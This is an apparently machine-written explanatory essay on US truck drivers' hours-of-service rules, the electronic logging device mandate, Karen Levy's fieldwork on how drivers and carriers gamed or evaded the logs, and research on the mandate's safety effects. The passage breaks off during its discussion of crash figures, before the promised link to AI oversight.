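# How truckers respond to electronic logs and driver cameras, and what this shows about overseeing AI agents

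## Hours limits, pay by the mile and the devices in the cab

In the United States, hours-of-service rules limit how long commercial truck drivers may drive and work before resting, to prevent crashes caused by fatigue. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), part of the Department of Transportation, writes and enforces the rules. Since December 2017, it has required most long-haul drivers to record their hours with an electronic logging device (ELD), which connects to the truck's engine and logs driving time automatically. Before that, most drivers kept their own records on paper. Many trucks now also carry cameras, some of which use AI to judge the driver's behavior.

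The limits are much older than the devices. In 1937 the Interstate Commerce Commission, then the regulator, said that a safe driver needs the chance to sleep about eight hours in every 24. Federal rules have capped truckers' hours ever since. According to Levinson's *'Data Driven' Review* (2023), truckers, their employers and their customers have got round the caps for just as long when money was at stake.

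### The limits

FMCSA's *Summary of Hours of Service Regulations* gives the current limits for freight drivers. After 10 consecutive hours off duty, a driver may drive for at most 11 hours, and all of that driving must fall within 14 consecutive hours of coming on duty. A driver also may not drive after 60 hours on duty in 7 days, or after 70 hours in 8 days if the company runs trucks every day of the week. Taking 34 consecutive hours off resets this count.

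Once the 14-hour window starts, it keeps running through lunch, a nap or a queue at a warehouse. The main way to pause it is to split the 10 hours of rest into two parts, with at least 7 hours in the sleeper berth (the bunk behind the seats) and at least 2 hours in the other part. Neither part then has to count toward the window. FMCSA's *Hours of Service of Drivers* (2020) set the current form of some smaller provisions, including a required 30-minute break after 8 hours of driving and permission to take up to two extra hours in bad conditions.

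### Pay, waiting and parking

The rules count hours, but most long-haul drivers earn by the mile. According to the National Academies' *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (2024), almost all drivers in the long-distance truckload business, which moves full trailers 150 miles or more, earn a piece rate that depends on the load and the distance. For that study the sociologist Steve Viscelli interviewed 45 employee drivers at truck stops in the autumn of 2023. Their median rate was 58.5 cents a mile. They averaged roughly 20 hours a week of work other than driving. Just over a third got any separate pay for such time, and those drivers called it infrequent and insignificant. (This was a convenience sample, so the figures illustrate the trade and do not measure it.)

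Paying by the mile suits carriers, the trade's term for trucking companies, which have anywhere from one truck to tens of thousands. It rewards steady effort from drivers who may be a thousand miles from a supervisor. It also fixes the labour cost of a load in advance and, as the National Academies point out, shifts the risk of delay onto the driver. The strength of the incentive depends on who owns the truck. An employee loses only wages when the truck stops. An independent owner-operator, who owns the truck and runs it as a small business, has the most at stake because the same rate per mile must also cover fuel, insurance and maintenance. Owner-operators who lease themselves and their trucks to a larger carrier fall somewhere in between.

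Drivers spend much of their time away from the wheel waiting at warehouses to load or unload. The trade calls excessive waiting detention, commonly counted from the two-hour mark. If a driver comes on duty at 6 a.m., the 14-hour window for driving closes at 8 p.m. If a warehouse then holds the truck for five hours, and inspection, fuel and paperwork take another hour, eight hours remain for driving instead of the legal eleven. *Costs and Consequences of Truck Driver Detention* (2024), from the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), the industry's research body, uses an average truck speed of about 40 miles an hour. At that speed and 58.5 cents a mile, the driver loses about $70 in pay over the three lost hours. If the carrier pays for detention from the third hour on, at ATRI's truckload median of $23 an hour, the driver gets back $69. If the carrier pays nothing, the driver can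 recover the loss only by driving faster or longer.

It is hard to tell which of those carriers is typical. In ATRI's survey 96.9 percent of carriers offered some detention pay, but the National Academies call it uncommon. Part of the difference is probably that ATRI asked carriers what they offer, while Viscelli asked drivers, typically at small firms, what they receive. ATRI estimates that even with detention pay, a truckload driver loses $889 a year, about 1.2 percent of annual pay. But that estimate assumes drivers receive the detention rate for every hour past the second, and it leaves out the first two hours at each stop. Drivers often get too little for waiting, and some get nothing, but "unpaid" is too strong as a general description.

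Estimates of how much drivers wait vary even more. ATRI's *New Research Documents Substantial Financial and Safety Impacts from Truck Driver Detention* (2024) puts detention at 39.3 percent of stops in 2023, based on drivers' own reports. Carriers in an FMCSA study published in 2014 put it at about 10 percent, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. By ATRI's figures, an ordinary truckload driver spends 173 hours a year in detention, equal to more than 15 full days of legal driving. GAO interviewed 302 drivers at four truck stops for *Commercial Motor Carriers* (2011), and about 80 percent of those who had experienced detention said it affected their ability to meet the hours limits.

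Drivers also need somewhere to park when their hours run out. In a 2024 ranking of industry concerns that Murray (2025) presents, drivers put truck parking first, ahead of pay (second), detention (fourth) and the ELD mandate (seventh). Carriers ranked parking seventh. A driver near the end of the window can stop early, while spaces remain, and give up the miles, or keep driving and perhaps still be searching for a space when time runs out.

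These conditions give drivers a financial reason to exceed the hours limit and to record less work than they did. Land Line's *Pay-by-the-mile system a 'killer,' driver compensation committee told* quotes a speaker at an open meeting of the National Academies committee, who warned that pay by the mile "will get you violations". The National Academies concluded, however, that the evidence is insufficient to determine whether pay methods affect safety, mainly because almost all drivers are paid by the mile, which leaves no comparison group. Some evidence does fit the theory. Kudo and Belzer's *Safe rates and unpaid labour* analysed a federal survey of long-haul drivers and found that those who were paid for non-driving work worked fewer hours. ATRI found that trucks drive faster after detention, which also fits, but that they drive faster beforehand too. Drivers can't be making up for a delay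 that hasn't happened yet, so tight schedules or the expectation of a wait must explain part of the extra speed.

In response to the complaint that the 14-hour window never pauses, FMCSA (2025) proposed a pilot programme in which drivers could stop the clock once, for between 30 minutes and three hours, including while they wait at a dock. A஁companion pilot would give drivers more ways to split their 10 hours of rest. The current limits still apply to everyone outside the pilots. Cannon (2026), in *FMCSA advances hours of service flexibility pilots ahead of 2027 expansion*, reported that small pre-tests ran from April to July 2026 and that the full study will recruit 512 drivers. Garner-Bunch (2026), in *Rethinking the clock*, reported that in October the agency was still publishing its plans for collecting the data.

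### Paper logs and electronic ones

A paper log is a grid that divides each 24 hours into quarter-hours. The driver filled it in by hand, marking each stretch of time as driving, on duty but not driving, off duty, or in the sleeper berth, and nothing in the truck contradicted the entries. A driver could record four hours at a loading dock as rest, or turn thirteen hours of driving into eleven by moving the start of the day. The National Academies describe it as widely recognised that drivers misstated their hours easily and often. Levinson describes how inspectors read through the book, questioned the driver, and compared the entries with databases and truck-stop receipts. Unless the driver confessed, they needed an outside document that contradicted the log.

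An ELD automatically records driving time, location and mileage when the truck moves. It cannot tell whether the driver is working or resting while the truck stands still, so the driver still enters that information. For this reason, FMCSA (2015), the rule that set the standards for the devices, requires carriers to keep up to eight supporting documents for each day a driver works, such as bills of lading, dispatch records, fuel receipts and payroll records.

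The driver and the carrier's staff may both edit the log within limits, but neither can change the device's original record. Viscelli told the National Academies committee that in practice a driver can adjust when an on-duty driving segment starts and ends, and can relabel driving as "personal conveyance", but cannot change the mileage.

Personal conveyance is off-duty driving, such as taking the truck to a restaurant after work, and it does not count against the hours limits. A recorder on the engine registers an errand and another 50 miles towards the next delivery in much the same way, so the log relies on the driver to label them correctly. The National Academies report that some drivers run beyond the 14-hour window by editing logs and using this allowance, although most large carriers do not let drivers use the truck for personal trips.

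The 2015 rule requires an ELD only to store working-time data for inspectors, but carriers can add software that follows the truck minute by minute and flags hard braking. This information gives dispatchers new ways to push drivers, so the rule bans harassment. It defines harassment as a carrier using information from the device when the carrier knew, or should have known, that this would lead the driver to break the hours limits or drive while ill or fatigued. The rule also requires a mute function so that messages do not wake a driver in the sleeper berth.

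AI dashcams extend monitoring from drivers' hours to their driving. Software classifies behavior in the video, such as holding a phone or looking away from the road, and alerts the driver, the carrier or both. The ELD rule does not require cameras. Carriers are free to install them in employees' cabs, but owner-operators on lease are legally contractors and can resist.

### The mandate

FMCSA first issued a rule on electronic recorders in April 2010. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association challenged it, and a federal appeals court struck it down in August 2011. Congress then ordered the agency, in a 2012 act called MAP-21, to make the devices compulsory. The agency published the new rule in December 2015, with a deadline of December 18, 2017.

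Strict enforcement began in April 2018, when inspectors started issuing out-of-service orders to drivers without a required device. Such an order bars a driver or truck from continuing until the driver has rested or someone has fixed the fault. Carriers that already used an older type of automatic recorder could keep it for two years past the deadline, so the mandate took full effect only in December 2019. (The National Academies date this to late 2018, which does not fit the rule's timetable.) Drivers who need a log on no more than 8 days in any 30 may still keep it on paper, and so may drivers of trucks from before model year 2000. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) lists the pre-2000 exemption among those it has recently affirmed. The hours limits still apply to both groups.

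FMCSA forecast that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year, but the crash record since 2017 does not support that forecast. At the higher of the two discount rates FMCSA used, the rule's yearly benefits came to about $3.0 billion, of which $2.4 billion came from reduced paperwork and just under $0.6 billion from fewer crashes. The yearly costs were $1.8 billion, so the crash savings alone would not have covered them. The estimate of crash savings also assumed that the devices would improve compliance with the hours limits and that better compliance would reduce crashes.

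### Who watches whom

| Party | Role | Whom it watches | Who watches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator (FMCSA) | Writes the rules, lists registered devices, funds state enforcement | Carriers and device sellers | Congress and the courts |
| Inspector | Checks logs and trucks at the roadside | Drivers and their trucks | FMCSA and the state |
| Carrier | Hires drivers and accepts loads | Its drivers, through ELD data and sometimes cameras | FMCSA |
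| Driver | Drives, and enters what the ELD cannot record | Nobody | Inspector and carrier |
| Device seller | Makes and registers ELDs | Nobody, though its product records the driver | FMCSA, which can remove a model from its list |
| Customer (shipper, receiver or broker) | Sets pick-up times and delivery deadlines | Whether the truck arrives on time | Hardly anyone, where drivers' hours are concerned |

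Inspectors across North America use criteria from the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance (CVSA), their joint body, to decide when to take a driver or truck off the road.

The roles in these columns overlap in some awkward ways. A carrier is supposed to police its drivers' hours, yet it earns its revenue from the miles they drive. GAO found in 2011 that about 80 percent of carriers ran between one and six vehicles, and an owner-operator who is the carrier's only driver has to check their own log. Device sellers also have a conflict of interest. They register a product on their own statement that it meets the rules (self-certification), and their customers are the carriers whose compliance the product records.

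Shippers and receivers cause much of the delay but, as GAO observed, truckers bear most of the cost. An ELD records that a truck stood at a warehouse for five hours, but not whose fault it was. FMCSA prohibits carriers, brokers and customers from pressuring drivers to break the safety rules, but a slow loading dock can put a driver in the same position without anyone asking for a violation.

### Gaming, evasion and open objection

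Some of those under watch simply comply. The responses that cause trouble for an overseer, or give it useful information, fall under three headings.

Gaming a measure means satisfying it while defeating its purpose, without falsifying the record. A driver who speeds to fit more miles into 11 legal hours has an accurate log but may be more dangerous than before.

Evasion means preventing the monitor from recording what happened, or falsifying its record. Examples include disconnecting an ELD and fabricating electronic logs, as in the cases that came to light in 2025 and 2026. A smaller example is a driver falsely logging a wait at a dock as off duty while having to stay ready to move the truck. If the carrier had released the driver from duty, the same entry would be true and lawful, but the engine data would be the same in both cases.

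Drivers who object openly dispute the monitoring itself without tampering with the record. They refuse a camera, quit, file a complaint, sue or bargain through a union. Owner-operators did this when they challenged the 2010 rule in court, which delayed compulsory electronic logs by several years.

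## What Karen Levy's fieldwork among truckers found

Karen Levy, a sociologist and lawyer at Cornell University, began interviewing truckers in 2011, six years before electronic logs became compulsory. Her book *Data Driven* (2022) follows drivers, carriers and inspectors through the change. Her earlier article *The Contexts of Control* (2015) describes how monitoring moves information from drivers to their companies, and *Digital Surveillance in the Hypermasculine Workplace* (2016) describes how it conflicts with truckers' ideas about manly work. Her research is ethnography, meaning she spent time among the people she studied, watched some of them work and asked them to explain it.

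### Truck stops, bars and four firms

*Surveillance and the Loneliness of the Long-distance Trucker* (2023) recounts that in the summer of 2011 Levy was a doctoral student at Princeton with a research internship at Intel, near Portland, Oregon. She heard a radio story about truckers who were angry at the proposed mandate, so she went to a truck stop outside the city to see whether drivers would talk to her, and they did. In *Truckers 'canaries' in the tech coal mine*, an interview with the trucking magazine Overdrive, she estimates that she visited a couple of dozen truck stops over the years, across the Midwest and later on the East Coast. She also visited four trucking firms and talked to drivers who used paper logs as well as those who used electronic ones.

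Most of the fieldwork took place between 2011 and 2014. Levy calls the timing partly strategic, since a researcher who arrived after the mandate could not have seen how paper logs worked. It also means that most of the electronic logs she saw in use were ones carriers had chosen to buy. She interviewed many more drivers after the mandate, but the core of the fieldwork covers early adopters and people who dreaded the deadline.

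Levy did many of her first interviews in truck-stop bars. Drivers there were on a break, so they lost no money by talking, and a bartender who knew the regulars suggested people for her to meet. She says in *Scripturient Interview* (2023) that she also read many product manuals and attended regulatory meetings about technical standards. In a 2014 newspaper article quoted by Sleep Review, she wrote that she had spoken with "hundreds of truckers and other industry stakeholders", a figure that combines drivers with others in the industry.

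Levy's interviews are useful for learning how truckers get round a rule, but they are a poor way to count how many do. Drivers with time to sit in a bar are not a random sample of truckers, and those who had left the trade were unlikely to be there. Some interviewees also exaggerated for her benefit. Levy keeps such stories as evidence of how drivers want others to see them, and she points out that a researcher often can't watch people do what they describe. The stories are reasonable evidence of what drivers think of the device, but weaker evidence that a particular driver did what he said.

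Device sellers were keen to hear from Levy how drivers cheated their products. She refused, because she did not think it a respectful use of what drivers had told her. (The book has a chapter on the methods all the same, so a seller could read about them there.)

### Who decides when a driver is tired

Drivers resented having someone else judge when they needed to rest. In the slides for a talk, *RoboTruckers*, Levy (2021) quotes a driver who said they did not need "a federal baby-sitter in the truck" and knew when to sleep "without a black box". In *Cyborg Trucking*, a 2022 interview published by Phenomenal World, Levy reports that many drivers said in-cab monitors made them feel like criminals or children. The most experienced drivers objected most. Some had driven millions of miles without an accident and took the device to mean that their employer and the government no longer trusted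 them.

An ELD measures a driver's hours, not tiredness. Federal law had overridden drivers' own judgment about when to drive since the 1930s, but with paper logs they could still follow that judgment by falsifying the record. A driver who felt sleepy at three in the afternoon could nap for two hours, drive later into the evening and write the day up as legal. With an electronic log, the same nap uses up two hours of the 14-hour window, and the driver may not be able to make up the time. Levy mentions an industry survey, which she notes was not representative, in which 78 percent of drivers said they felt more pressure after the mandate to keep driving when they thought it better to stop.

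She also ties the resentment to masculinity. In The Good Robot's *Worker Surveillance and the US Trucking Industry with Karen Levy*, she says that around 96 percent of US truckers are men. Many take pride in their stamina and in supporting a family. Being forced to stop by a device calls their stamina into question and interrupts their earning. One driver warned her against making too much of the cowboy talk. He said he drove tired because he could not otherwise feed his family, and acted as if stamina were fun because the job required it anyway.

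Gord Magill, a trucker who reviewed the book in *Panopticons of the Interstate* for American Affairs, rejects the claim that masculinity is still central to trucking. He thinks a traditional man has independence and is respected for his skill, and that the companies imposing these technologies have abandoned both. He and Levy disagree less than it seems. Levy argues that drivers resent monitoring because it takes away their independence and the respect they get for their skill.

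Cameras in the cab also burden some drivers more than others. Levy cites the oral historian Anne Balay, who found that some women and non-binary drivers carry a toilet in the truck because truck-stop bathrooms can be dangerous for them. A camera that films the whole cab takes that option away or makes it humiliating.

Drivers say they know when they are tired, but many acknowledged to Levy in interviews that they had worked without sleep for dangerously long stretches. They may well have known exactly how tired they were, but they kept going because they needed the money. The interviews therefore support the drivers' complaint that a clock is a crude substitute for judgment, but they give no reason to think that drivers under the same financial pressure would stop if the clock were gone.

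### What the dispatcher can see

A dispatcher assigns loads to drivers and follows their progress. In Overdrive's *Trucking's State of Surveillance*, the owner-operator Danny Derrick says that when he started in 1968, he checked in from a payphone once a day, at around ten in the morning. For the rest of the day, only the driver knew the state of the road, the weather and his own body. Several of Levy's interviewees called themselves the captain of their ship.

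Carriers run fleet management software on top of the electronic log, and it shows the dispatcher where the truck is, whether it is moving and how many legal hours the driver has left. In Levy's best-known example of the result, a dispatcher began messaging a driver at 12:57 p.m. to ask whether he was on his way, and at one point wrote three times in three minutes. The driver eventually answered that he could not talk and sleep at the same time. "Why aren't you rolling?" the dispatcher replied. "You have hours." When the driver reported a bad storm, the dispatcher wrote back that the Weather Channel was showing only a small rain shower in the area.

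The hours limit is meant to set when a driver must stop, but in this exchange the dispatcher used the same figure as proof that the driver was able to go. The law professor Ari Waldman points out in Jotwell that rain in the area is also not the same as rain on the road in front of the truck. The dispatcher now had numbers to use in disputing the driver's word.

Levinson presents such pressure as something Levy observed in her research. In fact she told Overdrive that she took the exchange from a December 2013 issue of *Land Line*, which had printed it because it was so extreme. It proves that a dispatcher with this software could behave this way, and nothing about how many did. (The federal ban on harassment through the devices came later.)

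Companies also brought the data into drivers' social lives. In a transcript of Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast, Levy describes carriers that ranked drivers by fuel efficiency and posted the list in the office. One carrier that delivered to restaurants rewarded good scores with gift certificates for those restaurants. Another paid drivers' wives small bonuses, in the wives' own names, when their husbands met the fuel target. The theory was that a wife who expected the money would help supervise her husband.

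The data can also help truckers. Records of where trucks stand still show which warehouses keep them waiting, and software firms have used these records to build tools that show the average wait at a given customer. An owner-operator can use such a tool to turn down a load or ask for more money, but it is much less useful to an employee who must take the loads a dispatcher assigns. Levy calls this benefit a silver lining that does not redeem the rest. Supporters of the mandate had promised that the data would help with waiting and parking, but Magill thinks neither has improved.

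### What companies add to the required device

In *Labor Under Many Eyes*, Levy compares the mandate to a modest-sounding order that every worker buy a phone that makes calls. Nearly every phone on sale also has a camera, a location tracker and an internet connection. Similarly, sellers usually bundle the ELD into a system that can also report speed, fuel use and departures from the planned route, and sometimes film the driver's eyelids for signs of sleepiness.

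She calls the result surveillance interoperability. The government, the employer and outside companies want different things from the data, but monitoring by one makes monitoring by the others cheaper or easier to justify. Once a carrier has to buy the hardware, it can track other things for little extra money. One seller, Omnitracs, had a model that searched drivers' hours data for signs that someone was about to quit. Insurers offered discounts to carriers that shared their data, although Levy had not seen this affect premiums across the industry. Other firms sell drivers reserved parking spaces.

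Large carriers opposed the mandate at first. According to Levy, they changed their minds as they saw what else they could do with the data and realised that the cost would burden smaller competitors more. FMCSA knew that many carriers would buy systems that did more than the mandate required, and it based part of its estimate of costs and benefits on them. Regulators discussed limiting companies' other uses of the required data, but no limit was adopted. Levy still favours one, and suggests forcing sellers to separate the legally required recorder from the rest of the system, or requiring companies to delete data once it has served its legal purpose.

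It is less clear how much of the extra tracking the mandate caused. Magill remembers reading and typing satellite messages for his father, also a trucker, on a Qualcomm system in the summer of 1993. The storm exchange happened four years before the mandate took effect. Large carriers evidently had their own reasons to monitor drivers, and some would have bought cameras without any law. The mandate probably made the most difference to small carriers that would not otherwise have bought a device. Levy's fieldwork, most of it done before 2015, can't measure that difference.

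### Inspectors in the cab

When logs were on paper, drivers handed the logbook out of the window and waited while the inspector checked it elsewhere. The early electronic logs stayed in the truck, so inspectors had to climb into the cab and read a screen with the driver sitting beside them. Officers did not know how to work all of the many models on the market, and some asked the driver for help.

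Levy found that this changed the mood of an inspection. An officer who needs a driver's help with the menus can't easily cross-examine that driver. She describes the device as a "convenient common enemy" that briefly united officer and driver in frustration. Some officers gave the electronic record only a quick look, and others avoided inspecting one if they could. Drivers noticed, and some put stickers on their trucks saying they had an electronic log when they didn't, because the sticker alone could dissuade an officer from asking to see any log.

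In her report on the federal grant that helped fund the work, which Grantome reproduces, Levy suggests that electronic enforcement may look more perfect than it is, partly because people stop checking. Officers were suspicious of paper logs, but they seem to have assumed that electronic ones were sound, or at least that looking for a fault was not worth the embarrassment.

Levinson sums up the outcome as fewer and less effective inspections. The fieldwork makes that plausible, but Levy described encounters and had no before-and-after count of inspections. Officers have had years of practice since, and Levy has said that many of the technical standards she studied are now moot. The sticker trick worked only while some trucks had electronic logs, others did not, and officers could not tell which. That period has largely passed, except for trucks that remain exempt.

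### How drivers resisted, and who helped them

Levy told The Good Robot that lots of truckers had described smashing the device after their company made them install it. This is the crudest form of evasion, and the carrier can easily detect it. Magill suspects that this kind of interference got more than a few drivers fired.

A ghost log is harder to spot. The driver uses up 11 hours of driving under one name, then signs in under another for 11 more. Drivers did this on paper too. With electronic logs, some carriers had a spare demonstration account from the device seller that could serve as the second driver. The devices still recorded the truck's distance accurately, but the log listed the wrong driver.

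Levy saw a dispatcher arrange a subtler method. A driver had called to say that he had run out of hours four miles from his destination. The dispatcher told him to pull over and then roll the rest of the way at under 15 miles an hour, because the device would not register driving below that speed. Nobody altered the log and the device worked as configured, so this belongs with gaming, though it comes close to evasion because the log left out real driving. The 2015 rule limits the threshold to 5 miles an hour, so with a compliant device the same four miles would take at least 48 minutes instead of 16.

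Collective action was rarer. The book describes the Black Smoke Matters protests of 2019, in which truckers demonstrated against regulation, but Levy told Phenomenal World that she did not find a single driver who seemed excited about acting collectively. Long-haul drivers work alone and seldom meet the same colleagues twice. About 60 percent of the industry belonged to unions in the early 1970s, before deregulation, but unionised long-haul drivers are now hard to find. Drivers did use truck stops and message boards to share advice on getting round the device.

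Other drivers quit. Some older drivers told Levy they would leave because this was no longer the job they had signed up for. She thinks this makes the roads more dangerous, because experienced drivers have the best safety records and the newcomers who replace them mind the monitoring less. Her evidence comes from conversations, and she concedes that the data here are less clear. A driver who threatens to quit may stay, and turnover in trucking was very high long before the mandate. In late 2018, a proposed resolution in the House of Representatives called for a study of how many drivers had stopped driving because of the devices, but according to Magill, the resolution died in committee.

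Levy was surprised by how often companies tolerated these methods or suggested them. The dispatcher who recommended rolling at low speed worked for the carrier, as did whoever handed out the spare accounts. Carriers wanted the control over drivers that the devices gave them, but they also wanted the freight to arrive. In some of the best-documented cases, the carrier responsible for enforcing the rule told the driver to break it, so it is misleading to treat the whole story as a contest between drivers and their overseers.

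Sun points out in *Data Driven ft. Karen Levy* that when drivers find clever ways to work longer than the law allows, much of the benefit goes to the companies whose pay arrangements made them want to. Magill finds Levy's treatment of this too narrow. A driver may exceed his hours to get home for the weekend, to keep an appointment, or on principle, and not to help the company. The same trip can still benefit both, since the carrier gets its load delivered and the driver gets home.

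### The rule and the reasons for breaking it

Levy argues that the mandate tightened enforcement of the hours limits without addressing why drivers exceeded them, above all because they were paid by the mile. She puts drivers' typical yearly pay at $110,000 in 1980 and $47,000 in 2022, evidently adjusted for inflation. She sees the false paper logs, which regulators treated as the problem, as a symptom. In her view, they also gave the industry the slack it needed to meet the schedules its customers had come to expect. If that slack is removed but pay and schedules stay the same, drivers have to respond to the pressure in other ways, such as by driving faster.

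Levy compares this to work-to-rule, a labor protest in which employees slow a business down by following every rule to the letter. It works only because everyone had relied on them to bend some of the rules. Similarly, a motorist ticketed for driving 66 miles an hour in a 65 zone would feel cheated, because drivers expect some leeway.

Levy does not want to abolish the devices. In a passage Levinson quotes, she says they "might well be one component" of a healthier industry if economic reform came with them. She wants drivers to be paid for all their working time, including time at the dock, and wants to end the exemption in federal labour law that denies them overtime. She writes that the ELD alone "doesn't solve this problem, or even attempt to do so."

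It is probably too strong to say that the mandate left the economic pressure to cheat untouched. Part of that pressure comes from competitors who promise faster delivery by ignoring the limits on driving hours, and a device in every truck ought to reduce their advantage. Levy reports that some drivers welcomed electronic logs for this reason. Enforcement could also raise pay, because carriers that can no longer hide the hours lost at warehouses may have to charge for them or hire more drivers. Paul Marhoefer, the trucker who interviewed Levy for Overdrive, said that he had had about seven raises since electronic logs came in and thought the change had been both good and bad. Levy answered that truckers' wages had mostly stagnated over the previous 15 years. Neither point is strong evidence about the mandate, because Marhoefer is one driver and average wages change for many other reasons.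 Nobody in this exchange showed that the mandate relieved the pressure by much.

The other half of the argument is that better pay would reduce the rule-breaking. The evidence for this is what drivers told Levy and economic research by others. The claim is plausible, but interviews can't provide the comparison group that the National Academies found missing.

Levinson's main complaint is that Levy leaves out a subsidy. Heavy trucks do far more damage to highways than their fuel taxes cover, so shipping by truck is artificially cheap and more common than it would otherwise be. He asks why taxpayers should also pay for the truck parking that Levy wants. His objection applies more to her remedies than to her explanation of the problem. Charging trucks for the damage would probably reduce their number, but a driver still paid by the mile would have the same reason to keep driving after a long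 wait at a warehouse.

In his Prospect review, *Data Driven* (2023), Peter Hoskin calls the book's view of trucking "library-bound, rather than roadside". That is hard to reconcile with Levy's fieldwork at two dozen truck stops and four firms, but it is fair to some of the evidence, since the book's most quoted scene came from a magazine. Waldman's review is more admiring but makes an important mistake in describing trucks with ELDs as unable to move once the driver's hours have run out. The device can't stop a truck. It records that the driver kept driving, and any consequences depend on whether an inspector or the carrier checks the record and acts on it.

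Levy did no crash analysis of her own. She has pointed out that the government lifted some of the hours rules during the pandemic and accidents did not rise, but she adds that there were fewer cars on the road, which makes the comparison nearly useless. She relied on other people's research for the effect of the electronic log mandate, including a 2021 study, *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, which found that drivers broke the hours limits less often once the devices became compulsory.

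## The 2017 US mandate: fewer hours violations, more unsafe driving

Levy expected that drivers who could no longer work past the legal limits would make up the time in other ways, such as driving faster. Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller, who study supply chains at US business schools, looked for this in government inspection and crash records. Their 2021 article in the Journal of Operations Management, *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring*, reports that small carriers broke the hours limits much less often after the mandate but received more citations for unsafe driving. They found no fall in crashes.

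The working paper *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2019) had already reported similar results. Most of the detailed figures in the trade press come from that version.

### Comparing small carriers with large ones

The researchers compared the largest carriers with small ones before and after the deadline, a method economists call difference-in-differences. Many of the largest carriers had installed electronic logs years earlier, so the deadline changed little for them, while most small carriers waited until the law forced them. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, any gap that opens between them after the deadline is the effect of the mandate. A simple count of crashes before and after the deadline would also reflect everything else that changed in 2018, such as the weather or the amount of freight on the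 road.

According to a summary from the University of Arkansas, where Balthrop works, the data run from the start of 2017 to September 1, 2018, and cover about four million roadside inspections and every crash recordable under federal rules. (A crash is recordable if someone dies or needs treatment away from the scene, or if a vehicle has to be towed.) Overdrive's *Study*, a news report on the working paper, adds that the inspections involved 224,878 carriers that haul other companies' freight across state lines. The comparison group was much smaller, with eight large carriers according to the university. *ELD Mandate* (Lockridge, 2022) gives the number as seven and reports that they had used the devices since the early or mid-2000s.

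The researchers split the 20 months into three periods: the months before the December 18, 2017 deadline, about three and a half months of light enforcement, and strict enforcement from April 1, 2018. The data include only five months of strict enforcement.

### Hours violations

MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?* covers violations that the three researchers class as intentional, such as a false log, a missing log or driving past the daily limit. Before the mandate, inspectors found such violations in 10.6 percent of inspections of independent owner-operators. The share fell to 8.0 percent under light enforcement and 6.0 percent under strict enforcement. The total drop was 43 percent, the same figure the university gives for single-truck carriers in the published article. Across all carriers, Overdrive reports a fall from 6 percent of inspections to 2.9 percent. The larger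 carriers had very few of these violations to begin with, and their share fell from 0.85 to 0.75 percent.

(Heavy Duty Trucking's *ELD Adoption Fails to Reduce Truck Accidents, Study Says* (2019) describes the overall change as a 36.7 percent fall under light enforcement and "a further 51.7%" under strict enforcement. The second number is actually the whole fall since before the mandate.)

FMCSA's figures also show a drop in hours violations, from 1.19 percent of inspections in December 2017 to 0.52 percent in November 2018, according to FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*. The agency's percentages are much lower than the researchers', presumably because the two define a violation differently.

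This pattern is hard to explain without the mandate, because violations dropped at both enforcement dates and dropped most among the carriers that had been slowest to buy the devices. Lockridge reports that citations for badly filled-in forms, once the vast majority of hours citations, had virtually disappeared, but this can't account for the drop because the researchers' count of intentional violations excludes such errors.

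How much drivers' real hours fell is less certain, because inspectors can only cite the violations they find. If inspectors trusted electronic logs and looked at them less closely, as Levy observed, the figures exaggerate the improvement. Fabricated logs, like those that came to light in 2025 and 2026, also exaggerate it. But ELDs expose long days that paper logs would have hidden, which raises the count of violations. Nobody has measured either effect, but the errors would have to be very large to cancel a fall of more than 40 percent in violations.

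The devices did not end hours violations. The rate for owner-operators levelled off at 5 to 6 percent, and the researchers suggest that some drivers take the risk because roadside inspections are rare.

### Unsafe driving

Inspectors also cite drivers for unsafe driving, which includes speeding, following too closely and changing lanes improperly. MHL News compared these violations in the first eight months of 2017 and 2018. Among owner-operators, they rose from 248 a week to 356, or about 43 percent. They rose 18.6 percent at carriers with two to six trucks and 6.5 percent at the large carriers that own their trucks.

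Overdrive reports a different comparison from the working paper. It sets the whole period before the mandate against the five months of strict enforcement:

| Trucks in the carrier | Crashes a week, before | Crashes a week, strict enforcement | Change in crashes | Change in unsafe-driving violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (owner-operators) | 154 | 160 | +3.9% | +35% |
| 2 to 6 | 242 | 247 | +2.1% | +17.5% |
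| 7 to 20 | 254 | 261 | +2.8% | +11% |
| 21 to 100 | 373 | 369 | −1.1% | +14% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 374 | 361 | −3.5% | +6% |
| Over 1,000 | 244 | 240 | −1.6% | +12% |

Both comparisons show by far the largest increase among owner-operators, but the estimated effect of the mandate depends on which large carriers are used to measure the general trend. If violations would have risen 6.5 percent without the mandate, the 43 percent rise implies that the mandate increased them by about 35 percent. If they would have risen 12 percent, as they did at carriers with over 1,000 trucks, the 35 percent rise in the table implies an effect of about 21 percent. The published estimate for single-truck carriers, which the university gives as 26 percent, falls between the two. The mandate seems to have increased violations by a fifth to a third.

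Steve Bryan, the head of the data firm Vigillo, disputed the finding as soon as the working paper came out. In *An alternative take on speeding violation rates under the ELD mandate*, he told the trade magazine CCJ that speeding violations across the industry had fallen dramatically between the eight months before April 1, 2018 and the eight months after. He credited the speed tracking that many carriers buy along with an ELD, because drivers slow down when the office can see how fast they're going.

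Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of dates and carriers. Bryan's "before" period includes the months of light enforcement, which would partly hide a rise that began with the December deadline. An industry-wide total can also fall while the smallest carriers get worse. But these differences don't fully explain the disagreement, since the working paper's unsafe-driving counts rose at carriers of every size. Bryan's total is a good reason to doubt that truckers in general sped up, but a weaker objection to the finding about owner-operators, who have no office staff watching their speed.

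### Why the crash figures are weaker

The best-known number from this research is an 11.6 percent increase in crashes among owner-operators. A University of Arkansas press release, *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds*, gives it alongside a 9 percent increase for carriers with 2 to 20 trucks. According to MHL News, the 11.6 percent is the raw change in weekly crashes between the same months of 2017 and 2018, and the 9 percent appears to be the same kind of figure. A raw change is not an estimate of the mandate's effect, because it does not account for extra trucks, extra miles, or any change in crashes at large carriers.

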